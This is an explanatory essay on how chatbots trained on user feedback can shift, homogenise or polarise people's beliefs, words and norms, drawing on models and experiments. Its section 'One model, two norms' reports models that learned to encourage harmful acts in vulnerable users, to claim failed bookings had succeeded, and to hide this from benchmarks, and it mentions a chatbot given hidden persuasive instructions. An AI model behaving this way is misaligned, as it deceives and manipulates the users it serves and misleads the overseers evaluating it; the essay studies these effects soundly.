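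Each belief has a precision, a measure of confidence that rises with the number of observations behind it. The chatbot multiplies every user's precision by λ₁, its trust in users, and users multiply the chatbot's precision by λ₂, their trust in the chatbot. A belief based on ten observations counts as ten observations if trust is 1, but as only one if trust is 0.1.

Users treat the chatbot as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their inflated confidence, and the next round inflates it further.

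Suppose one user hears of a restaurant that closed. The news has a weight of 1 in that user's belief and λ₁ in the chatbot's. When the chatbot passes on its estimate, the news gains a weight of λ₁λ₂ in the belief of every user. Added up over all of them, one trip round the loop contributes

G = (N − 1)λ₁λ₂

on top of the original weight. The second trip adds G² and the third G³. If G = 0.5, the total approaches 2. Users are then too confident, but later observations eventually count as much as earlier ones, so errors average out. If G = 1.1, every trip adds more than the one before. After 50 trips, the first observation has a total weight of about 1,280, while a new one has a weight of 1. Later evidence can no longer dislodge the belief, and it has locked in.

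Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs settle on the truth when G is 1 or less. When G is above 1, the probability that they settle exactly on the truth is zero. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 each way, G is exactly 1. In the researchers' simulations of this borderline case, beliefs still moved towards the truth but became overconfident. (As printed, the theorem refers to private beliefs, but those contain only a user's own observations and approach the truth in any case. The proof follows the aggregate beliefs, and the theorem makes sense only for them.)

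A belief that counts as false under the theorem can still be nearly right. With 100 users and G = 1.1, the final belief depends mainly on thousands of early observations. By a rough calculation, the error in their average would typically be about 2% of the error in a single observation. Lock-in would do more harm if most users shared a misconception from the start, or if the facts changed later, because new evidence would then arrive too late to matter.

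The threshold may also be harder to cross than it looks. With a million users, trust above 0.001 in each direction would be enough. But Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends. Training could work similarly. If a company gives its users a fixed combined weight, λ₁ falls as their number rises, and G stays the same. If that combined weight is 1, G equals λ₂, and beliefs lock in only if users give the chatbot's estimate more weight than its stated confidence deserves.

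Trust can also change with experience. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's reliance on an AI adviser shifted as they received feedback on its accuracy. In a second experiment without feedback, repeated exposure made no systematic difference. So λ₂ would probably fall if a chatbot kept getting checkable facts wrong. But it is much harder to check whether a business plan deserved the chatbot's praise, and users may never get feedback on its answer to a moral question.

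### Simulated users who end at the extremes

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 agents whose opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debate. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority", the same model with access to the whole group's beliefs, and then updated their own. A larger model scored every belief from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

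On all four topics, the agents converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg debate, they began divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended close together around 0.9.

The instructions may be a major reason the agents ended at extreme positions. When agents updated their beliefs, the prompt required them to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex, so a group that had converged on a moderate position would have had trouble expressing it.

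Some of the convergence may come from the agents themselves. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), language models playing people with different opinions lost 36–51% of the variance in those opinions within ten rounds, even when each ran alone. In fully connected groups, the loss was 71–98%. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports that people who updated their views tended to move further than the models did, and that people and models disagreed about which comments were convincing. The simulation is therefore reasonable evidence that language models in such a loop will converge, but weak evidence about people.

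### What changed in people's messages

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, collected over a year through a website offering access to the models. They extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the root. To measure variety, they mainly used a score based on the size of the smallest branch containing two concepts picked from users' messages. The score is near 1 when that branch is usually large, meaning people are writing about unrelated things, and 0 when everyone mentions the same concept. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

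The researchers then tested whether variety began to fall when the website switched to a newer version of a model. They used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data before the switch and another to the data after it, and checks whether the slope changes abruptly where the two meet. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, should change the slope gradually, so an abrupt change on the day of the switch suggests that the switch caused it.

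On the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three version changes that had enough data. Other measures gave broadly the same result for two of the changes. For the third, the change to the last version of GPT-3.5, most showed no clear effect and one gave weak evidence of the opposite.

A new version differs from the old one in many ways at once, which weakens this design. It may write better code, refuse different questions or attract people with different interests. Any of these could change what users type from the first day and produce the same turn in the curve, even if the company had never trained on users' messages. We also don't know whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. The analysis assumes that people on the website used the models much as ChatGPT's users did. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and write that they are not yet certain why the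 drops occurred.

The trends over the whole year are also inconclusive. Variety in moral, political and religious concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Variety across all concepts fell for both models.

To see whether the same people changed, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for date, language, conversation length and other factors. All six measures of variety fell as the number of version changes rose, but only two of the declines were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The decline in the main measure had a p-value of 0.07. Neither significant result would remain significant under the strictest common correction for running six tests, though that correction is conservative when the tests overlap as much as these do.

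Even a firm result would not show that people's beliefs had changed, because the analysis measures only what they wrote about. Someone could ask a chatbot about fewer moral questions without changing their mind on any of them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get better evidence by running randomised experiments on their own chatbots. For example, a company could assign some users to a version retrained on recent conversations and the rest to an otherwise identical version without that data.

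### When a shared model erases differences

People can become more like a chatbot without becoming identical to it or to one another. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) calculate how much of the variety among people remains. They study writing style, but the same equations could describe any habit that people partly adopt from a model.

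Let r be the share of a person's emails that would open with a compliment if the person wrote without help, and p the share of the model's drafts that do. In each round, the person moves part of the way towards a mixture of the two, and eventually settles at

x = (1 − c)r + cp

where c is conformity, the weight that the person gives to the model's norm. If everyone has the same c, the gap between any two people shrinks to 1 − c times the gap between their own preferences. It closes completely only if c is 1 or if they wanted the same thing to begin with.

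This holds whether or not the company retrains the model on what people write. Retraining changes where the group ends up, but not the gaps between its members. People keep putting some of their own preferences into their writing, and the model keeps learning from it, so as long as c is below 1 and the same for everyone, the model's norm moves to the average of the users' own preferences, wherever it started.

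In the invented example below, 90% of the model's email drafts start with a compliment. Half the users prefer to start 20% of their emails that way, and the other half prefer 60%.

| Conformity | Where users settle with a fixed model | Where users settle with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% and 60% | 20% and 60% |
| 0.5 | 55% and 75% | 30% and 50% |
| 0.9 | 83% and 87% | 38% and 42% |

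The retrained model ends at 40% in every row. At a conformity of 0.9, the two groups are almost indistinguishable in both columns, but with a fixed model they have adopted a habit that neither group wanted. Retraining on users' writing brings the norm back within the range of their preferences. At a conformity of exactly 1, users keep no preferences of their own, and the outcome with retraining depends on where the model and the users began.

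The people who conform least have the most influence on a retrained model. If the first group in the example has a conformity of 0.9 and the second has 0.5, the model settles at 53% instead of 40%, because the second group's writing contains more of its own preferences.

Retraining corrects the model in Thejaswi and colleagues' analysis, but it can lock in an error in Qiu and colleagues' theorem. The results differ because Thejaswi and colleagues give a person's own view a permanent, fixed share of the weight, while in Qiu and colleagues' model, confidence in the shared belief compounds until a person's own observations hardly count. Which result better describes a real chatbot depends on whether the chatbot's influence keeps growing with use or levels off.

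Thejaswi and colleagues do not account for the model's own biases. If iterated learning were added to their analysis, the norm would settle somewhere between the users' average and the norm that is easiest for the model to learn. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that personalised models preserve more of the differences between people than a shared model does.

People might choose to conform for good reasons, since a standard style can be clearer and may please reviewers. But a person who adopts it also makes everyone else's writing less distinctive by comparison. In a simplified game with a fixed model, Thejaswi and colleagues show that people who conform at all do so more than is best for the group, provided others value standing out. Suppose clarity is worth 3, sounding like oneself 1, and standing out from others 1. Each person then does best with a conformity of 0.67, although 0.5 would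 be best for the group. The group would have 2.25 times as much variety at 0.5 as at 0.67, measured by the squared distances between people. If nobody cares about standing out, a shared style is useful and causes no such loss.

### How far chatbots move people's opinions

Chatbots can change people's minds when they argue openly. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in such experiments discuss politics because researchers have asked them to.

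In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

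| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Equivalent shift in support for a policy | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval for the shift in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The chatbot said little or nothing about basic income to many people in the first group. It raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When the topic did come up, the chatbot typically devoted 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

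Low exposure doesn't fully explain why the covert arguments had so little effect. Among people who received at least one covert argument because of the instructions, the estimated shift was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect showed no sign of growing in weekly surveys.

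These results are weak evidence against the idea that a chatbot's influence compounds with use. Even the most exposed third had fewer than two persuasive conversations on average, too few to show much about the effect of years of exposure. The average shift over eight weeks was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so someone who began two points from the chatbot's position would have moved roughly 2.5% of the way toward it.

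*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses 7,200 trials in which 240 people repeatedly worked with an AI, and finds that their reported beliefs often did not visibly change. This is a reason for caution about averages of this kind, because a small average shift may combine many people whose beliefs stayed the same with a few whose beliefs changed a lot. However, some of the apparent lack of change may come from people giving rounded answers.

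Opportunities for political persuasion also seem to be rare outside experiments. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, despite the strong results from studies.

Some norms, such as flattery, apply to topics that users raise themselves. A chatbot that has drifted towards praising business plans will praise them whenever someone asks about one. Another part of Velez and colleagues' study is closer to this situation. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained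 three weeks later. So when people raise a topic themselves, a slanted chatbot can have a moderate effect that partly lasts.

The main experiment also tested only arguments against people's existing views, whereas a model that has learned from users' approval is more likely to agree with them. People may accept agreement more easily, but it changes their views only if it makes them more extreme or more certain, and the experiment did not measure that effect.

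Participants noticed the covert arguments to some extent. They were more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Each difference was 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations. Training a model on whether users return would therefore weakly discourage it from expressing opinions that users notice and dislike. But the two groups used the chatbot about equally during the study.

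Writing with a model may influence people differently from talking to it. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a language model that favoured one side of a debate. The model's help changed both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards.

### Words people pick up and words they avoid

People seem to adopt a chatbot's words readily. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed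 anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

The experiment measured an effect over minutes, and adopting a synonym takes no effort. To look for lasting changes, Yakura and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts. Geng, Chen and colleagues' *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) had already found words typical of language models in conference talks, but speakers often write talks in advance and may have used ChatGPT to help. For the podcasts, Yakura's team estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, using other words whose frequency had changed in a similar way before its release.

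Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcasts than the estimate. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the statistical evidence was firm for only 13.

Use of "delve" then fell. In the latest six months of data, to April 2026, it appeared in 15% fewer science and technology podcasts than expected. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once they associated it with AI. But OpenAI's newer models also use it much less, so people may simply have been hearing it less often. Other words typical of AI writing, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have kept their gains.

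Han (2026) argues in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that a linguistic form favoured by chatbots may become an ordinary part of the language, may spread until people recognise it as AI's and drop it, or may fail to spread because of existing habits. Avoidance would work against lock-in, because a form becomes easier to recognise as it becomes more common. Han also distinguishes spread from convergence. "Delve" could become more common while people's vocabularies remained as varied as before.

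Han's account suggests a test that could show whether people use a word less because they avoid it or because they encounter it less often. If they are avoiding it, then among words that models still favour equally, those the public recognises as typical of AI should decline and the others should not. If people are mainly repeating what they read, their usage should follow each new version of the model after a delay, whether or not the public associates the word with AI.

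People who avoid a chatbot's style may still be persuaded by its arguments. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policies were just as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated, even though most participants believed the label. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to opposing views when they thought the message came from AI. Saying "delve" can make someone sound like a chatbot, which may be embarrassing, but an opinion picked up from a chatbot doesn't reveal its source. Users may therefore take longer to notice a drifted norm in a chatbot's advice than to reject one in its stock phrases.

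People who have adopted a model's views or wording can pass them on to others without the model being retrained. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe this as a social loop that determines what future training data will contain. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) analyses a case where an AI system with a fixed bias alters the opinions people send each other, and the effect grows as they respond to the altered versions. A company that stopped training on chats and ratings would still find its model's influence in public text. Estimates cited by Liapis and Panagopoulos suggest that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and had helped write up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases by the end of that year.

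## When different groups get different norms

A chatbot polarizes if it develops lasting, separate norms for different groups of users. Whether this happens depends on how much each group influences the other's norm and on whether the groups want different things.

### Two groups that conform and mix

Suppose that both groups would like either kind of answer and differ only in what they are used to. The conformist recursion then shows when they stay apart. (What follows is a calculation from that recursion, not a published result.) In each round, a group first conforms internally with strength D, so its share of flattering answers, p, becomes

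c(p) = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

It then takes a share m of its influence from the other group:

p₁′ = (1 − m)c(p₁) + m·c(p₂)

The equation for p₂ is the same with the groups swapped.

Let one group start at ½ + x and the other at ½ − x. Conformity multiplies the distance x by 1 + D/2 − 2Dx², which pushes the groups apart. Mixing multiplies it by 1 − 2m, which pulls them together. The groups stop moving when these two factors multiply to 1, or

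x² = [1 + D/2 − 1/(1 − 2m)]/(2D)

With D = 0.2 and m = 0.02, one group rests at 88% flattery and the other at 12%.

With m = 0.04, the formula gives 68% and 32%, but this balance is unstable. If both groups shift slightly towards flattery, mixing can't correct the shift, because they have moved together. Only conformity can, and it does so only when each group has a large majority. A small shared shift is multiplied by 1 + D/2 − 6Dx² in each round, which is below 1 when x² is above 1/12. One group must therefore be above 79% and the other below 21%. Combining this with the formula for x² gives the condition for a stable split:

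m < D/(2(3 + D))

For D = 0.2, the limit is 3.1%. At m = 4%, which is above that limit, a small imbalance between the groups doubles about every 12 rounds until both groups settle on the same norm. At D = 1, the strongest conformity in the three-person model, the limit is still only 12.5%.

A group's final norm also depends on where it starts. With D = 0.2 and m = 0.02, a group that begins at 35% flattery becomes mostly frank, even if the other group is at 90%, while a group that begins at 45% shifts to flattery.

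### What models of migration find

Researchers have also studied how conformity and mixing work against each other in human and animal populations, where the mixing comes from migration. *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* (Denton, Ram and colleagues, 2020) revisits Boyd and Richerson's models and finds that conformity does not always maintain differences between groups, contrary to a common claim.

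*Movement and conformity interact to establish local behavioural traditions in animal populations* describes simulations of two sub-populations. Without conformity, both usually ended up with a mixture of behaviours. When conformity was strong relative to movement between them, each kept its own tradition. When it was weak relative to movement, one behaviour took over both, and their relative sizes influenced which one.

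Mesoudi's *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* seems more optimistic about diversity, concluding that surprisingly little conformity among migrants is enough to maintain realistic differences between groups. The recursion above is consistent with this as long as mixing is rare. Its condition can be rearranged as D > 6m/(1 − 2m), so D must exceed about 0.06 when m is 1% but 0.75 when m is 10%.

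In the simulations in *Bridging theory and data*, doubling the migration rate from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the differences between groups most when conformity was of intermediate strength. Under unbiased copying, the groups already differed little at the lower rate, and under strong conformity, their differences mostly persisted at the higher one. If chatbots behave similarly, a modest change in how much a company personalises its model could have a large effect in some cases and almost none in others.

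All of this assumes that people conform to whatever is common. Models of opinions on a continuous scale have often assumed that people conform to the average instead. But if half a population is on the far left and half on the far right, the average is in the centre, where nobody's opinion lies. In *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026) define conformity as a preference for clusters of common views, and report that this fits data on human decisions better under many conditions. In a polarized population, copying the average would draw the two camps together, whereas copying the nearest cluster could leave them where they are.

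### How much a chatbot mixes its users

If a company trains one model on everyone's signals and gives it no information about who is asking, two equal groups mix completely. In the recursion, m is then 50%, and no amount of conformity can keep the groups' norms different. Personalisation, memory, and rival models for opposing audiences all lower m.

To see how far m would have to fall, suppose a group's norm depends on its own signals with weight t and on everyone's signals with weight 1 − t. Half of everyone's signals come from the other group, so m = (1 − t)/2. With D = 0.2, a split is stable only if t is above 94%. By this calculation, the groups' norms would still converge in a chatbot that remembers a few facts about each user but otherwise learns from everybody.

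But training can exaggerate majorities far more than it does at D = 0.2. If each round squares the odds of the more common answer, as in the earlier example with γ = 2, the same method gives a limit of 19% for m. A stable split then requires only that t be above 62%.

Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, reach a similar figure with a different model. Two groups hold opinions between −1 and 1 and adjust them in response to the messages they receive. Michaud and Jansson identify three ways for the groups to polarize:

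- People accept information more readily when it fits what they already think.
- Each group hears mostly from its own members.
- An intermediary, such as an AI system, adapts each message to the position of the person receiving it.

The third can split the groups even if all the messages come from one fully mixed source. In their example, the communication channel doubles weak signals. A split becomes possible once tailoring accounts for half of what people receive, but it is stable only when that share exceeds 62%. Between those values, the groups can stay on opposite sides for a while, but a small shared shift sends them towards consensus. These thresholds match those for γ = 2 because squaring the odds also doubles small departures from an even split.

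An AI that rewrites messages before they are mixed might make everyone's posts more extreme, but if both groups then receive the same mixture, the rewriting can't give them different inputs. A company that wanted to reverse a split between the groups would therefore need to know its cause. Showing people a wider range of sources would help if each group had been hearing only from itself, but it would do much less if the chatbot was slanting every source towards the reader's own view.

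Michaud and Jansson's deliberately simple model tracks only the average opinion of each group and doesn't let people change groups. They stress that tailoring doesn't always polarize. In some experiments they cite, personalised AI messages were more persuasive, but in another, personalisation did not consistently beat a generic message. One study found that AI-powered search can encourage people to seek out information that supports their views. In others, AI mediators helped groups find common ground, and conversations with AI reduced polarization. Michaud and Jansson note that such experiments do not establish what happens to a whole population over a long period.

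### Groups that want different things

So far, the groups have differed only in their habits. If their tastes also differ, they can split without conformity. Suppose one group prefers flattery with s = 0.1, the other prefers frankness equally strongly, and D = 0. The table gives another illustrative calculation, comparing where these groups end up to where conformity alone would leave them.

| Influence from the other group (m) | Conformity only (D = 0.2) | Opposite tastes only (s = 0.1) |
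|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% and 5% | 91% and 9% |
| 2% | 88% and 12% | 83% and 17% |
| 3% | 80% and 20% | 77% and 23% |
| 4% | groups merge | 73% and 27% |
| 10% | groups merge | 60% and 40% |

When the groups have opposite tastes, more mixing narrows the gap gradually, with no threshold. Each group reaches the same resting point from any mixed start. The gap closes completely only at m = 50%, where the two tastes cancel out and the shared norm stays wherever it was. Partial personalisation is therefore much more likely to divide users who want different things than users who only started out differently.

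The signals that companies collect may also make tastes look further apart than they are. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people usually mention only their first choice. They say "this is how we do it here" but seldom add what the second-best option would be. A system that learns only from first choices can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer to the other side's first choice.

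Half of a chatbot's users might rank feedback styles from best to worst as gentle, balanced and blunt, while the other half rank them in reverse. If users see all three and the company records only their favourites, balanced feedback gets no votes. A model trained on those picks will learn to be gentle or blunt, and when it can't tell which kind of user it is talking to, it will badly disappoint about half of them. Comparing two replies at a time loses less information. Balanced feedback would tie with each of the others, so the model could still learn to give it. Asking people which replies they find acceptable would show the advantage of balanced feedback, which is that both groups can accept it.

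Leibo and colleagues present this as one of many possible mechanisms of polarization, and derive it from their theory without testing it. It is most relevant to feedback such as picking one answer out of several. A thumbs-up lets people approve of a second choice, but people rarely give such ratings, which suggests that most second choices go unmarked.

### One model, two norms

Polarization can occur within a single model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports training models that each treated a small minority of users one way and everyone else another.

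The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked with simulated users about topics such as drinking, gambling and anger. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both. They then repeated this with the new version until the ratings stopped rising.

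In the first experiments, every user was "gameable", meaning that they might rate harmful replies highly. Within a few rounds, a model that had behaved well in almost all cases began to encourage violence, theft and drug use when users wanted approval for them. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to sell medicine from work to buy lottery tickets, the model called this "more like a temporary loan". In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the model learned to tell users that their bookings had gone through. In a third, it began to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme.

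Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone seeking help with a personal problem would reward bad advice, so they made only some users gameable. A note in the chatbot's memory described these users as gullible or dependent on it, and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening at even smaller percentages.

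The model learned to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to do this faster than before, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, nothing distinguished the users at first, and the model had to infer each user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. Poor identification thus has an effect similar to raising m, since each group receives some of the treatment that the other group rewards.

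Standard tests missed most of the harmful behaviour. Two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity often showed no change after training, even when all users had been gameable. When only 2% of users had been gameable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the original's. Benchmark questions lack the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Averages over real conversations would not help much either, since a complete change for 2% of users moves the overall p by only two percentage points.

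Two remedies had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, did little to reduce the harm but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking.

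These experiments are good evidence that training on user feedback can produce two norms in one set of weights. They don't test the conformity threshold, because the two kinds of user rewarded different things from the start. The result is closer to the last column of the table, with a very low m, because the model could recognise each group.

These results are weaker evidence about how often this happens in real chatbots. All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the simulated ratings need only be plausible for a small minority of real people, since a small minority was enough to produce the effect. Testing this on real users would be expensive and, with topics like these, hard to justify ethically. However, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training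 on feedback from real people taught language models to mislead those people about whether answers were correct.

The models were also small by current standards. Harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models too, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, but the frontier models of 2026 are far more capable. Frontier models can probably infer more about a user from a few messages, which would make targeting easier. But their safety training is different, which might make the harmful replies too rare for feedback to reinforce.

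Paid annotators are less vulnerable to this kind of targeting. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so annotation mixes everyone's preferences and the model can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's rating, by contrast, comes with that user's memory, history and writing style. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if a company trains a separate add-on to the model for each user.

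### Whether separate norms are a problem

Harmful advice to vulnerable people is clearly bad, but many differences in norms between groups are acceptable. A comedy writer and a kindergarten teacher should get different answers from a chatbot. Leibo and colleagues go further and recommend that communities adapt a shared base model to their own standards and keep updating it with feedback from members. They argue that people disagree deeply about values, and that societies work by managing those disagreements rather than resolving them. A single norm for everybody would impose some groups' values on others.

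They expect users to push in this direction anyway, as some did when they left large social networks for smaller ones whose rules suited them better. If people choose chatbots in the same way, and each company trains on its own users, m will fall even if no company decides to personalise anything. Rival chatbots would still share some influences, such as public text, which would keep m above zero.

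Leibo and colleagues also recognise the dangers of letting groups set their own norms. An extremist network could instruct its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they see no simple rule for when the maker of the base model should step in. They are particularly worried about companion chatbots, because adapting to one user's biases makes commercial sense. They retell a case in which a man swapped racist memes with a friend as a joke and came to believe them within about six months. A companion chatbot that mirrored its user could have the same effect as the friend. They suggest that companions should represent the norms of the wider society as well as the user's own, and object mildly when the user breaks them.

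It is less certain that a chatbot that agrees with each user would polarize a whole society. According to Leibo and colleagues, people who use social media more, or see more like-minded sources there, tend to be more polarized. But in several experiments, showing people opposing views had no effect, and in some it made them more polarized. A chatbot may also have less social influence than a social media feed. A one-sided feed makes it seem that a person's friends all agree, but users can't learn what their friends think from a chatbot's answer. They may also see the chatbot as a company's representative rather than a member of their own group.

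Communities could also keep their own models without becoming isolated. Leibo and colleagues mention federated learning, in which local models share what they have learned with a common model without revealing the conversations. If the communities then updated their own versions from the common model, each would absorb some of the others' norms. Differences that rested on habit alone might disappear, while those that reflected what people wanted would shrink but remain.

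## How a small group of raters can set the norm

A chatbot that gives everyone the same kind of answer may still reflect the preferences of a few people. They might supply most of the ratings, care about something that others don't, refuse to change their minds, or have more influence with the developer. Each of these can lead to minority capture, but how large the group must be varies widely.

### When a few people do most of the rating

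If 5% of users rate answers 20 times as often as everyone else, they supply 51% of the ratings. More generally, if a share a of users rate k times as often as the others, their share of the ratings is

ak/(ak + 1 − a)

Most people rarely or never rate a chatbot. On Meta AI, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns. Those ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two-thirds of the users rated nothing.

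Feedback forms give people little reason to respond. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), which tested such forms with eBay's users and staff, found that the forms often didn't mention any benefit to the person filling them in. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, warns that those who do respond may be more likely to rate notably helpful or notably bad answers.

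Companies can also look for approval in users' messages, but this feedback is skewed too. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often left without saying so. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found that positive feedback was rare, and that the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than average.

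These studies show that few people rate, but not how unevenly the ratings are spread among those who do. *3D Arena* (2025) gives better figures, from a public voting site for AI-generated 3D models. It reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 people, of whom 3.7% cast more than 50 votes each. The paper describes this as broad engagement without a few dominant "super voters". But those 300 or so people must have cast at least 12% of the votes, and the published figures are consistent with a share of more than half.

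Paid annotation can be far more concentrated. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (2023) reports that five people supplied half of another well-known dataset, and that the people behind such data are overwhelmingly US-based, English-speaking crowdworkers aged 25 to 34 with master's degrees.

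Unequal participation changes a norm only if the heavy raters want something different from everyone else. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It analyses 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed, and finds that standards rose among both regular raters and newcomers. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.9 percentage points a month among people who kept voting, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The increase among regular raters therefore doesn't show that they become harder to please than newcomers. During 2024, when most people voted, voters showed no trend in how often they chose the stronger model. The website identifies voters by their network address, so one person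 may count as several voters, or several people as one.

A small difference in taste can matter when a choice is close. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which removing a handful of votes changed which model ranked first. If a company uses ratings to choose between two nearly equal versions of a chatbot, a few enthusiasts could determine which version everyone gets.

### When most people don't care

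Suppose 90% of ratings come from people who have no preference between A and B and split evenly, while the other 10% all favour A. Then A gets 55% of the ratings. By the amplification formula, a model trained on these ratings with β = 0.1 gives A 88% of the time.

If a share w of the ratings comes from people who always choose A, and the other ratings split evenly, the odds of A in the trained model are approximately exp(2w/β). Halving the penalty β therefore raises those odds as much as doubling the minority's share of ratings. The table shows how often the model would answer A after ideal training, starting from a reference model that answers A half the time.

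| Ratings from people who all favour A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 73% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The minority has even more influence if its members rate more often than other users. If only 0.5% of users care, but they rate 20 times as often as the others, they supply about 9% of the ratings. With β = 0.1, A would then make up 86% of answers.

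Many ratings may be close to random. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on the better answer only about 63% of the time. If they always agreed on the clear cases and guessed on the rest, they would have guessed on 74% of pairs. The true share is probably lower, since some of the disagreement must reflect differences in taste.

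A mild preference among the majority is enough to stop the minority. In the example with 10% committed to A, B takes a slight lead if the other raters prefer it by 56% to 44%. If they prefer it by 60% to 40%, training with β = 0.1 reduces A to 17% of answers.

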